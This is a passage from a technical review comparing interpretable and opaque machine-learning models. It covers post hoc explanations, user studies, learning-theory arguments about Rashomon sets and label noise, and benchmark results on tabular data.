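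A developer can run the original model and the one that explains it on any case and see whether their outputs agree. It is harder to tell whether they agree for the same reasons. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated the COMPAS reoffending score with a linear model. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS does not appear to be linear. If its scores fall along a curve with age, a straight line will fit them badly. The linear model could then have used race, which is correlated with age in the data, to correct some of the error, even if COMPAS did not use race.

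Crook and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mainly to methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Other methods use the network's internal workings, and researchers can check whether the results reflect those workings. They cite tests by Adebayo and colleagues of several methods for making heat maps. Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Passing is some evidence that a method reflects the model, but it does not show that a map includes everything that influenced the output.

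A partial explanation can still answer a specific question. Suppose a bank's opaque model rejects a loan application. An employee reruns the model with the applicant's income raised by $2,000, and it approves the loan. The employee can then say that an extra $2,000 of income would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation is exactly right about that applicant, although it provides little information about how the model treats anyone else. Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would replace the model does not apply here, because this explanation is not meant to predict other cases.

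Crook and colleagues also argue that an incomplete explanation can expose a fault. For example, a heat map can show that a pneumonia classifier is responding to a label in the corner of the scan, even if the map leaves out much else. A complete account might even hide the fault in a mass of detail. But they acknowledge that heat maps show only the most important features, so a weaker influence, such as a small bias against a protected group, could go unnoticed. Partial explanations are therefore better at revealing a particular fault than at showing that a model has none.

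### Do people understand readable models better?

Both sides usually assume that people understand a decision tree or a linear model better than a random forest. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this with 168 people who worked in US schools and 168 who worked in real estate. For the school workers, the models predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer tutoring to up to a quarter of students. For the real estate workers, they predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of the houses.

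Each participant saw one interpretable model and one opaque model, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. The opaque model was a random forest, which some participants saw with attributions from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Every model came with an overview of its most important features. Participants then predicted the model's output for a particular student or house and named its most important feature overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

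Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between interpretable and opaque models on either task. For predicting the output, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference) was 0.30 in both settings. For naming the feature, it was 0.09 in education and 0.11 in housing. Participants in both settings rated the interpretable models as more confusing, a statistically significant difference.

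People had the most trouble naming the most important feature when they saw the decision tree. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear regression chose the house's grade, as did 75 of the 88 who saw the forest with SHAP. The 76 who saw the tree mostly split between three different features. Bell and colleagues think many picked the feature at the top of the diagram or one near the bottom, even though the overview told them which features mattered. They compare an opaque model to a television, which people can use without knowing how it produces a picture.

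This is good evidence that choosing a model from a supposedly readable family does not guarantee that users will understand it. It is weaker evidence about whether readable models help people improve a system. Participants spent about nine or ten minutes on the survey, and none of the tasks involved finding an error. Con Edison's engineers, by contrast, knew the equipment and worked with Rudin's team for years. The list of important features also made the forest much less opaque and largely gave away the answer to the second task.

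Bell and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy, which allows a small test of a common claim about government. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* argues that less transparent models will often be more useful where many influences interact, as they do in much of public policy. In both settings, the best opaque model was right 89% of the time and the best interpretable model 88%. Bell and colleagues then looked only at the quarter of cases that each model ranked highest, since the school or the assessors could act on no more than that. In education, the best opaque and interpretable models tied, with 77% of their positive predictions correct. In housing, the figure was 85% for boosted trees, the best opaque model, and 78% for the best interpretable model, a difference that could matter to the assessors. But the opaque model that participants had seen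 and been able to understand was a random forest, which also scored 78%.

### Rudin's reply to Breiman

In a 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin argues that by "simple" models he seems to have meant only linear models and trees built by CART, the algorithm that he and three colleagues published in 1984. CART chooses one split at a time by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall, so a more accurate tree of the same size may exist. Computers in 1984 could not have searched for it, but newer algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Linear models require risk to change with age in a straight line, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A GAM can represent that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper. Breiman had therefore compared complex models with readable ones that were weaker than they needed to be.

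Bruce Hoadley, who commented on Breiman's paper in 2001, had built a large credit scorecard at Fair Isaac (now FICO) that added up points for many characteristics of a borrower. On held-out data it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had developed earlier from the same data. Hoadley tried adding interactions between characteristics, but none improved the scorecard. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm for noisy problems.

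Her reply shows that Breiman's comparison was incomplete, but she does not repeat it with modern trees. On his diabetes data, a better tree would need to reduce the error by only 1.1 percentage points to match the forest. On his letters data, it would need to remove nearly three-quarters of the single tree's errors.

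## How limiting the choice of models changes the error

A theory from Dziugaite and colleagues can explain why readable models nearly matched opaque ones on some of Breiman's datasets but not others, and it also allows for cases in which the interpretable model does better. In their theory, an interpretability requirement restricts a training algorithm that could otherwise pick any model from a set $\mathcal{H}$ to a smaller set $\mathcal{H}_I$ of models that somebody has judged interpretable. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all decision trees, for example, $\mathcal{H}_I$ might contain the trees with at most eight leaves. With or without the requirement, the algorithm picks the available model that makes the fewest errors on the training examples.

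### Approximation error and estimation error

The risk of the chosen model $\hat{h}$, meaning its probability of error on a new case, is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{risk}(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \text{risk}(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\text{risk}(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \text{risk}(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the risk of the best model in the set, which even unlimited data could not reduce. The estimation error is the extra risk from having only a sample, because the model that fits the sample best is usually not the best model overall. Overfitting adds to the estimation error.

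An interpretability requirement can't lower the approximation error. Every model in $\mathcal{H}_I$ is also in $\mathcal{H}$, so the best model in $\mathcal{H}$ is at least as good as the best in $\mathcal{H}_I$.

The requirement may lower the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer bad models that could fit the sample well by luck. The usual measure of a set's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can split three points (not in a row) into two groups in all eight ways, but there are always some groupings of four points that no line can produce. A subset never has a higher VC dimension than the full set. If $d$ is the VC dimension and $m$ the number of training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimation error is no more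 than a constant multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

This limit falls when $d$ is smaller. It also falls as the sample grows, with four times as many examples roughly halving it.

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. The best opaque model would be wrong 10% of the time and the best interpretable model 12%. With 500 training records, estimation error adds 6 percentage points to the opaque model's error rate and 1.5 to the interpretable model's, and both amounts are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records.

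| Training records | Risk of the opaque model | Risk of the interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% + 6% = 16% | 12% + 1.5% = 13.5% |
| 2,530 | 10% + 2.67% = 12.67% | 12% + 0.67% = 12.67% |
| 50,000 | 10% + 0.6% = 10.6% | 12% + 0.15% = 12.15% |

The interpretability requirement makes the clinic's model more accurate with 500 records but less accurate with 50,000. The interpretable and opaque models have equal error when the opaque model's extra estimation error, which is 4.5 points at 500 records, falls to 2 points, the difference between their approximation errors. Solving $4.5\sqrt{500/m} = 2$ gives $m \approx 2{,}530$ records.

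Any restriction that left the clinic with an equally good and equally inflexible set of models would have the same effect, whether or not people could understand the models. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions follow from limiting the choice of models, not from any particular idea of interpretability. For example, the clinic could have reduced its estimation error by using a boosted ensemble with fewer, shallower trees, which would still be opaque. A developer who already adjusts a model's complexity by testing on held-out data gets much of this benefit without an interpretability requirement. The requirement helps most when a developer would otherwise use a model too flexible for the data.

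The theory also leaves out the process Rudin describes. Dziugaite and colleagues assume that people decide which models are interpretable without looking at the training sample, and that the data stay fixed. Con Edison's engineers looked at models fitted to their records and then helped to correct the records. Any accuracy gained from those corrections would be in addition to a gain from lower estimation error.

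### When the readable model is too hard to find

A good interpretable model may exist but be impractical to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic, a formula that answers yes if all the conditions on at least one of three lists are true. A hospital might admit patients who are over 80 and have a fever, or who have low oxygen and a fast pulse, or who have low blood pressure and are confused. Such a formula is easy to read. But even if one fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably learn formulas of this form in a time that grows only as a power of $n$, the number of conditions to choose from, unless two classes of computing problem called RP and NP are the same. Most computer scientists doubt that they are.

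The problem becomes manageable if the algorithm can write its answer in a different form. Taking one condition from each list gives a clause such as "over 80, or low oxygen, or low blood pressure". The hospital's formula is true exactly when all eight such clauses are true. An algorithm can start with every possible clause of three conditions and delete each one that is false for some patient whose correct answer was yes. With 20 conditions, each present or absent, there are $40^3$, or 64,000, clauses to check. A computer can check them quickly, but thousands may remain, and few people could follow the result. The longer form also needs more data. With $n$ conditions, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with $n^3$ instead of $n$.

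This result describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, so it doesn't mean that ordinary problems are too hard. The CORELS algorithm found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. On a larger problem, a developer might have to stop the search early and accept a readable model that is worse than the best one available. The loss from stopping early, which Dziugaite and colleagues call optimisation error, adds to the other two.

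### When many models are nearly as good as the best

The approximation error of the clinic's interpretable models was 2 points higher than that of its opaque ones. Rudin and her colleagues at Duke have tried to work out when this difference is close to zero. Their theory builds on Breiman's observation, which he called the Rashomon effect, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

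Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ as all the models whose training loss is within a margin $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}, \qquad \text{Rashomon ratio} = \frac{\text{volume of } \hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta)}{\text{volume of } \mathcal{F}}$$

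Here $\hat{L}$ is the training loss and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest loss. If the class is finite, volume can mean the number of models. For example, if 1,000 of the 100,000 models in a class have an error within one percentage point of the best, the Rashomon ratio for that margin is 1%.

If readable models were a random sample of the class, a large ratio would make it likely that some were good. When 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 526 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one good model. When only 0.1% are good, the same chance requires a sample of 5,156. Semenova and colleagues admit that this assumption is artificial because nobody picks readable models at random.

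The main argument uses distance instead of chance. The distance between two models could be, for example, the share of cases on which their predictions differ. Suppose that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$ of it. A ball, meaning all the models within $\delta$ of a good complex model, then contains at least one simple model. If four such balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least four different simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best complex one. The largest number of balls that fit without overlapping is called the packing number.

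The argument also depends on a smooth loss, so that models close to each other have similar losses. Error rate meets this condition under the distance used here, because two models that disagree on 1% of cases cannot differ in error by more than one percentage point.

The assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones is enough to guarantee a simple model whose error is at most $\delta$ higher than that of the best complex model, even if there are few other good models. A large Rashomon set has room for bigger balls, so simple models can be further apart and still fall inside them. It also provides a choice of several simple models instead of one.

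Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because any boosted ensemble of trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree, and shallow trees are close to deeper ones that do not overfit. On the FICO credit data, for example, a tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time, as were the boosted trees and the neural network. But the single tree that exactly matches an ensemble may be too deep to read. A mathematical result cited by Semenova and colleagues also suggests caution. It covers models that divide the space of possible inputs into $N$ regions and give one prediction for each, much as a tree does. With $d$ inputs, the guaranteed distance from a smooth complex function shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many regions, or 1,024 times as many for ten inputs. The guarantee is therefore useful for readable models only when few inputs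 matter.

Semenova and colleagues ran five algorithms, including logistic regression, single trees and boosted trees, on 38 public classification datasets to see whether large Rashomon sets go with accurate simple models. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data, favouring trees likely to be good and then correcting for that bias. A tree counted as good if its error was within 5 points of the lowest that any of the algorithms achieved. Even the large ratios were only around $10^{-37}$%, because there are so many possible trees. On the datasets with large ratios, the five algorithms had accuracies within about 5 points of each other and performed about as well on test data as on training data. The algorithms also tied on some datasets with small ratios, so a tie does not prove that the Rashomon set is large. Semenova and colleagues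 still recommend running several standard algorithms first, because a tie suggests that a readable model is worth looking for.

A margin of 5 points is wide for a dispute about accuracy. Under it, the clinic's two models would count as equally good, although one has a 2-point disadvantage that more data cannot remove. The tree and the forest would also count as equally good on Breiman's breast cancer data, although the tree made about twice as many errors.

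In another experiment on the same datasets, Semenova and colleagues increased the maximum depth of the trees from one level to seven. At first, the error generally fell while the Rashomon ratio changed little. Then the error levelled off and the ratio dropped sharply. Some easier datasets showed only the drop in the ratio, because a very shallow tree already fitted them well. Semenova and colleagues suggest choosing the depth at the turning point between these two stages, beyond which a deeper tree adds little accuracy.

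### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that so many tables of data have large Rashomon sets because of noise in the outcomes, called label noise.

It begins with the effect of noise on the loss. Suppose that each label in the data flips from yes to no, or from no to yes, with probability $\rho$. A model with an error rate of $e$ on the clean labels then has an error rate on the noisy ones of

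$$e_\rho = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = (1-2\rho)\,e + \rho$$

When the noise rate $\rho$ is 20%, an error rate of 10% becomes 26%. The variance of the loss, which is $e(1-e)$ when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Noise also narrows the gap between models' error rates. In the clinic example, the best interpretable model's error would rise from 12% to 27.2%, which is 1.2 points above the best opaque model's error instead of 2. If the estimation errors stayed the same, the clinic would need about 7,030 records for the opaque model to become the more accurate one, compared with 2,530 without noise.

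The next step is that higher variance makes it harder to predict test performance from training performance. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the true Rashomon set satisfies

$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \le \frac{2}{3n} \log \frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} \log \frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

where $L$ is the true risk, $n$ is the number of training examples, $|R|$ is the number of models whose true risk is close to the best, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the loss among those models. More noise increases $\sigma^2$ and so weakens the guarantee. A weaker guarantee does not prove that models will generalise worse, but the experiments point the same way. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, the gap between training accuracy and validation accuracy widened for trees of a fixed depth.

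An analyst who sees this gap will choose a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated such an analyst with cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. As they added noise, cross-validation selected shallower trees, and fewer trees in boosted ensembles.

Finally, a simpler class has a larger share of good models. Each extra level of a decision tree multiplies the number of possible trees, and most of the additional trees are bad. Semenova and colleagues prove that this share, called the Rashomon ratio, falls with depth if two conditions hold. Every leaf of a good tree must classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and there must be enough uninformative features that a tree using only those would not be good. They also measured the ratio on 19 datasets and found that it fell as trees or linear models became more complex.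 Because so many models in the simpler class are good, the packing argument suggests that an even simpler model may do about as well.

These steps explain why a careful analyst with noisy data tends to end up with a fairly simple model even if nobody demands one. An interpretability requirement should then reduce accuracy only slightly, because the analyst has already given up most of the complexity. But noise reduces the best opaque model's advantage without removing it. A lender with millions of records would have almost no estimation error and could still lose the 1.2 points. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments instead of tight mathematical bounds. In one experiment, adding up to 25% label noise to 12 datasets increased the number of good trees of depth four on average.

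Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, work out how much simpler the models should become. Many algorithms for readable models, including CORELS, minimise the error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each extra rule or leaf. On noisy labels the algorithm minimises, on average, $(1-2\rho)e + \rho + \lambda \times \text{size}$. Dropping the constant $\rho$ and dividing by $1-2\rho$ does not change which model is best, so this is the same as minimising

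$$e + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho} \times \text{size}$$

on the clean labels. If $\rho$ is 25%, the penalty doubles. A rule that would reduce the error on clean labels by 2 points reduces it by only 1 point on the noisy labels, so it has to be twice as useful to be worth including.

Boner and colleagues also prove that when noise leads the algorithm to a simpler model, that model has a higher error on the clean labels, although the lost accuracy may be hard to see in noisy test data. Their conference slides list eight datasets on reoffending and credit for which trees with only 4 to 10 leaves were as accurate as black boxes.

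### Noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin thinks that noisy problems, such as predicting loan defaults, and non-noisy ones, such as recognising objects in photographs, are different enough to be separate subfields of machine learning, though neither has a name. If a complicated rule determines the labels with no randomness, few models will perform nearly as well as the best one, and a simple model will probably not be among them.

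Explaining an opaque model is a non-noisy problem of this kind, because a simple model that imitates it has to match outputs that contain no randomness. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when people approximate an existing model, even on data where a simple model could predict the real outcomes as well as the opaque one. For example, a short tree might predict loan defaults as accurately as a neural network but predict the network's outputs poorly.

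Dziugaite and colleagues' theory gives another reason why requiring interpretability may reduce accuracy more when there is little noise. If the best opaque model makes almost no errors, the upper bound on its estimation error can shrink in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the sample size. Increasing the sample from 500 to 50,000 would then divide the bound by 100 instead of 10. If every interpretable model makes a substantial number of errors, the bound for the interpretable set shrinks at the slower rate, so the set's lower flexibility may bring no advantage.

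Well-separated classes, like noise, can produce many good models. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has little noise, but Rudin and colleagues say almost any method does well on it because the classes are far apart. This may not hold for every readable model. On Breiman's postal digits, which are similar images, a single tree made almost three times as many errors as the random forest.

How noisy a problem is also depends on what the records contain. Two patients of the same age and blood pressure may have different outcomes that their scans or doctors' notes would explain. A developer who leaves out the scans and notes to keep the model readable creates some of the noise that makes a simple model look sufficient.

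### Very large models that generalise well

The clinic example assumed that the more flexible set of models had the larger estimation error, as most statisticians would have expected until recently. In the traditional account, a model's test error first falls as it gains parameters, because it can capture more real patterns, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. But Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, review evidence that the test error can fall again if the number of parameters keeps growing well beyond the number of training examples, a pattern called double descent.

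Dubova and colleagues give the example of fitting polynomials to noisy points scattered around a cubic curve (a polynomial of degree 3). A straight line can't bend to follow the points, while a polynomial of degree 3 fits them well. One of degree 20 swings wildly between the points, but one of degree 1,000 is again close to the true curve. Many different polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through all the training points, and the fitting procedure tends to select a smooth one. Dubova and colleagues call this implicit regularisation, because the developer never specified a preference for simpler curves.

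Double descent is consistent with the formula for estimation error, because the formula sets only an upper limit. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the model an algorithm selects can generalise much better than the worst one in the set. Because of double descent, however, developers cannot assume that an interpretable model will have an advantage when data are scarce. If the training procedure kept the opaque model's estimation error at 500 records to 2 percentage points instead of 6, its risk would be 12%, lower than the interpretable model's 13.5%.

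These results weaken the argument that a readable model will be more accurate because it is less able to overfit, but they leave open whether it can be just as accurate. They also don't show that larger models are generally better, since the polynomial of degree 3, with four coefficients, did about as well as the one with 1,001. They are consistent with Rudin's observation that neural networks have gained little on noisy tabular data.

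### Wrong assumptions and unreadable small models

The cubic succeeded because it had the same form as the curve that produced the data. A developer who limits a model has to assume something about the world, such as that most inputs do not matter or that risk rises in a straight line. Dubova and colleagues say that good assumptions help a model learn from little data. It is reasonable to start by assuming that an untested drug has no effect, since most drugs that researchers test have none. But aspirin is known to affect the body in several ways, so a model that assumes it has no side effects would probably predict badly.

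A wrong assumption raises the approximation error, and more data will not correct it. The assumption can also make a readable model misleading. Dubova and colleagues cite an analysis of LEGO prices in which the relationship between a set's price and the minimum age on its box could be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model included other variables, such as the number and weight of the pieces. The coefficient for age was easy to read in each version, but a reader would draw a different conclusion about LEGO prices from each.

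One way to reduce this risk is to train a complex model first and use it to build a simpler one. Dubova and colleagues describe psychologists who fitted a complex model to about 40 million moral decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment, then used it to improve simpler models based on psychological theory. They also cite work in which simple models derived from complex ones were more accurate than simple models trained directly on the data. Rudin and colleagues also recommend starting with black boxes, but only to find out what accuracy an interpretable model has to match. A requirement that the final model be interpretable would allow either approach.

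The theory has another weakness as an argument for interpretability. It is about flexibility, and an inflexible model is not always understandable. Dubova and colleagues distinguish how many patterns a model could fit from how many meaningful parts it has. They mention a formula with one adjustable number that is flexible enough to draw anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, yet nobody could say what the number means. A computational model of working memory, by contrast, contains thousands of artificial neurons, but scientists can understand it by thinking about brain areas instead of single cells. Experts can misunderstand even very simple models. In one study that Dubova and colleagues cite, academic economists drew wrong conclusions from a linear regression with one variable and did not notice.

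An interpretability requirement will reduce estimation error only if the models that satisfy it are also less flexible. Limiting a decision tree to eight leaves makes it both easier to interpret and less flexible. Allowing any generalised additive model (GAM) would do less to prevent overfitting, since a GAM can have thousands of curves, each with many steps. Requiring only post hoc explanations would usually not affect estimation error.

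### Data from a different source

These guarantees all apply to new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Rudin and colleagues criticise the standard approach to machine learning for assuming that new cases will come from that distribution. The invented model that predicts pneumonia from a printed ward label has only one rule, so its estimation error is close to zero, but it still fails at a hospital without the label.

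Rashomon sets help explain why a distribution shift can separate models that seemed equally good. Such models can rely on different features, as they did on the FICO data, and so behave differently on new data. Rudin and colleagues cite a study by D'Amour and colleagues in which changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines how training starts, could dramatically alter a model's behaviour. The tasks included medical imaging and predicting patients' risks from health records. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that even a perfectly accurate explanation of a large neural network describes only one member of its Rashomon set, and that another training run could produce an equally good network that works differently inside. The paper's approach is to narrow the set during training.

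A developer who expects a distribution shift can choose from the Rashomon set among models that rely on different features and have nearly the same measured accuracy. But the set may not include the model that would work best elsewhere. Suppose that another pneumonia model bases its predictions only on the lungs, not the ward label, and is right 85% of the time at every hospital. At the hospital that supplied the training data, it is 5 points less accurate than the model that uses the label, so a developer who considered only models within 1 point of the best would exclude it.

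## How interpretable and opaque models compare on accuracy

In theory, requiring interpretability should reduce accuracy only slightly where outcomes are noisy and more where they are not, but only experiments can measure the loss. Most experiments use tabular data. The main interpretable model in the larger comparisons is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM built from boosted trees, which can include terms for pairs of features.

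### Additive models against boosted trees

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of GAM and seven common machine-learning models on 20 public tables. They tuned each model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is a modest claim, because a few ties would be enough to rule out a strict trade-off, in which the more interpretable model always predicts less well. GAMs could still be slightly less accurate on most tables, or much less accurate on some.

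*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 tables, gives a better idea of the size of the gap. It rates methods on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one method's rating is $D$ points above another's, the first should be more accurate on a share of datasets equal to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

The best version of the EBM had a rating of 1,292. LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, had 1,532, and the best neural network had 1,569. LightGBM's 240-point lead over the EBM means it should win on about 80% of datasets.

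Elo ratings count wins regardless of their size. The benchmark also measures how much a method's error would fall, on average, if a developer switched to the best method for each dataset. The average reduction was 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. For example, if an EBM was wrong 10% of the time, the best method would be wrong about 8.6% of the time. GAMs therefore lose to boosted trees on most of these datasets, but by a modest amount on average.

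### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate opaque models for tables. They are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. An analyst gives the model the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and it outputs predictions without further training.

*TabAbax* (2026), a report on one such model, lists the TabArena ratings of 99 methods as of October 2026. Kumo-Tabular, the leading foundation model, was rated 1,957. The best versions of LightGBM and CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, were rated 1,411 and 1,400. Ratings depend on which methods are included, so these figures can't be compared with those from 2025. But a lead of 546 points means that Kumo-Tabular should beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. Since LightGBM was already ahead of the EBM, developers probably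 now give up more accuracy by choosing a GAM.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared GAMs directly with foundation models such as TabICLv2, which is built for tabular data. Some of the average accuracies they reported on four collections of classification datasets are below.

| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
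|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The EBM was within 2 points of CatBoost on every collection and about level with it on two. It trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. But it beat logistic regression by 4.1 to 7.6 points, so the choice between the EBM and logistic regression, both interpretable, mattered more here than the choice between the EBM and boosted trees.

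The gap was wider when the outcome was a number instead of a category. On 119 datasets of this kind, the EBM's average error, measured relative to the spread of the outcomes, was 0.601. That was about 12% larger than CatBoost's error of 0.537 and 25% larger than TabICLv2's error of 0.479.

Eisenberg and colleagues did not tune any of the models, and they ran the EBM without terms for pairs of features, which probably made it less accurate. They also used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, which should have favoured the EBM if less flexible models have lower estimation error. TabICLv2 still did better, perhaps because its earlier training on other tables gives it good assumptions about which patterns are likely.

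On a noisy problem with plenty of data, interpretable models can be almost as accurate as opaque ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to predict who had ever had a heart attack. In the main comparison, ten models had AUCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, 0.8440. Even logistic regression scored 0.8405. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided in advance to ignore differences below 0.005, and the EBM was within that margin of every other model. The EBM also took only 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

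When the models were applied without retraining to 430,755 people from the next year's survey, the EBM's AUC fell by 0.0016 and TabICL's by 0.0009, both negligible. Interpretability made no visible difference to how well the models generalised to new data, but this was an easy test, since the same organisation ran both surveys and asked mostly the same questions.

Foundation models may also be weak on noisy problems. *TabAbax* removed artificial tables with unpredictable outcomes from its training data, and warns that this could make the model less accurate on real tables with a weak signal, which are common.

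### Differences among interpretable methods

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison, on 216 tables, but included only interpretable methods, so it cannot measure any loss of accuracy from choosing them over opaque models. It does show how much the choice of interpretable method affects accuracy.

On the 137 tables with numerical outcomes, the EBM ranked first among nine methods. The next three were symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data; IGANN, a GAM built from neural networks; and polynomial regression with a penalty that removes unneeded terms. Single decision trees and linear models did worse. On the 79 tables with yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly behind, but the other five methods had no consistent order. Billa and colleagues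 tried to predict the winner from features of each dataset, such as its size and how much its classes overlapped, but could not do so reliably. A developer with a yes-or-no problem therefore has to try several methods.

The same study also tested the methods under distribution shift. For numerical outcomes, Billa and colleagues withheld each quarter of the range of outcomes from training in turn, then tested on it. For example, a model might be trained on the cheapest three-quarters of houses and tested on the rest. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN stayed at the top of the ranking, while polynomial regression and decision trees fell. A tree that averages the training outcomes in each leaf cannot predict a price above the highest in its training data, and a polynomial's predictions can become extreme outside the range of its data. But the ranking does not show how much accuracy each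 method lost, or whether opaque models would have lost more.

Readable models can also take longer to train. GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree, took about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree algorithm. Its trees had far fewer nodes but were slightly less accurate. This partly supports Rudin's reply to Breiman that he had compared random forests with poorly optimised trees. Better optimisation made the trees smaller, but it did not make them more accurate, which they would need to be to match a forest.

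Symbolic regression did well on small tables but became less competitive as the number of rows grew. Billa and colleagues gave it more time on some tables, but its accuracy did not improve. Its formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, so they concluded that its bias toward short formulas was too strong. This is what the theory of approximation error would predict.

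### Interactions and newer designs

A plain GAM does worst when the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, the effect of the hour on bicycle use depends on the day, because commuters ride at 8 a.m. on working days but not on Sundays. Obster studied bicycle traffic in four cities and found a significant negative correlation between interpretability and predictive performance, even among models that are interpretable by design.

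*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates the problem with artificial data in which

$$y = x_1^2 + \log|x_2| \, \sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_3\right)$$

and all three features vary between −1 and 1. Moving $x_2$ away from zero raises $y$ when $x_3$ is positive and lowers it when $x_3$ is negative. A GAM has only one curve for $x_2$, so the two effects cancel and the curve is almost flat. The GAM explained 53% of the variation in $y$, compared with 97% for an EBM with terms for pairs of features.

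Terms for pairs have a drawback. Each is a surface instead of a curve, and a reader may have to combine several surfaces to find the effect of one feature. The paper's alternative, CALM, gives a feature more than one curve and uses simple conditions on the other features to choose between them:

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i^{(r_i)}(x_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the group that a case belongs to, based on its other features. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the curve adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. To find these groups, the training procedure first fits an opaque boosted ensemble and uses it to identify features whose effects vary from case to case. It then fits the curves to the original data.

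CALM explained 96% of the variation in artificial data from the formula above, but did less well on real data. The paper compares it with an EBM without pairs and with XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, on 24 datasets. It counts a difference only if it exceeds the variation between repeated tests. XGBoost beat the EBM on 12 of the 14 datasets with numerical outcomes, but on only 5 of the 10 classification datasets. Where XGBoost was ahead, CALM typically closed about a third of the gap. Allowing up to three conditions for each curve instead of two raised the share of the gap closed from 37% to 49% for numerical outcomes, but doubled the typical number of interactions a reader has to follow.

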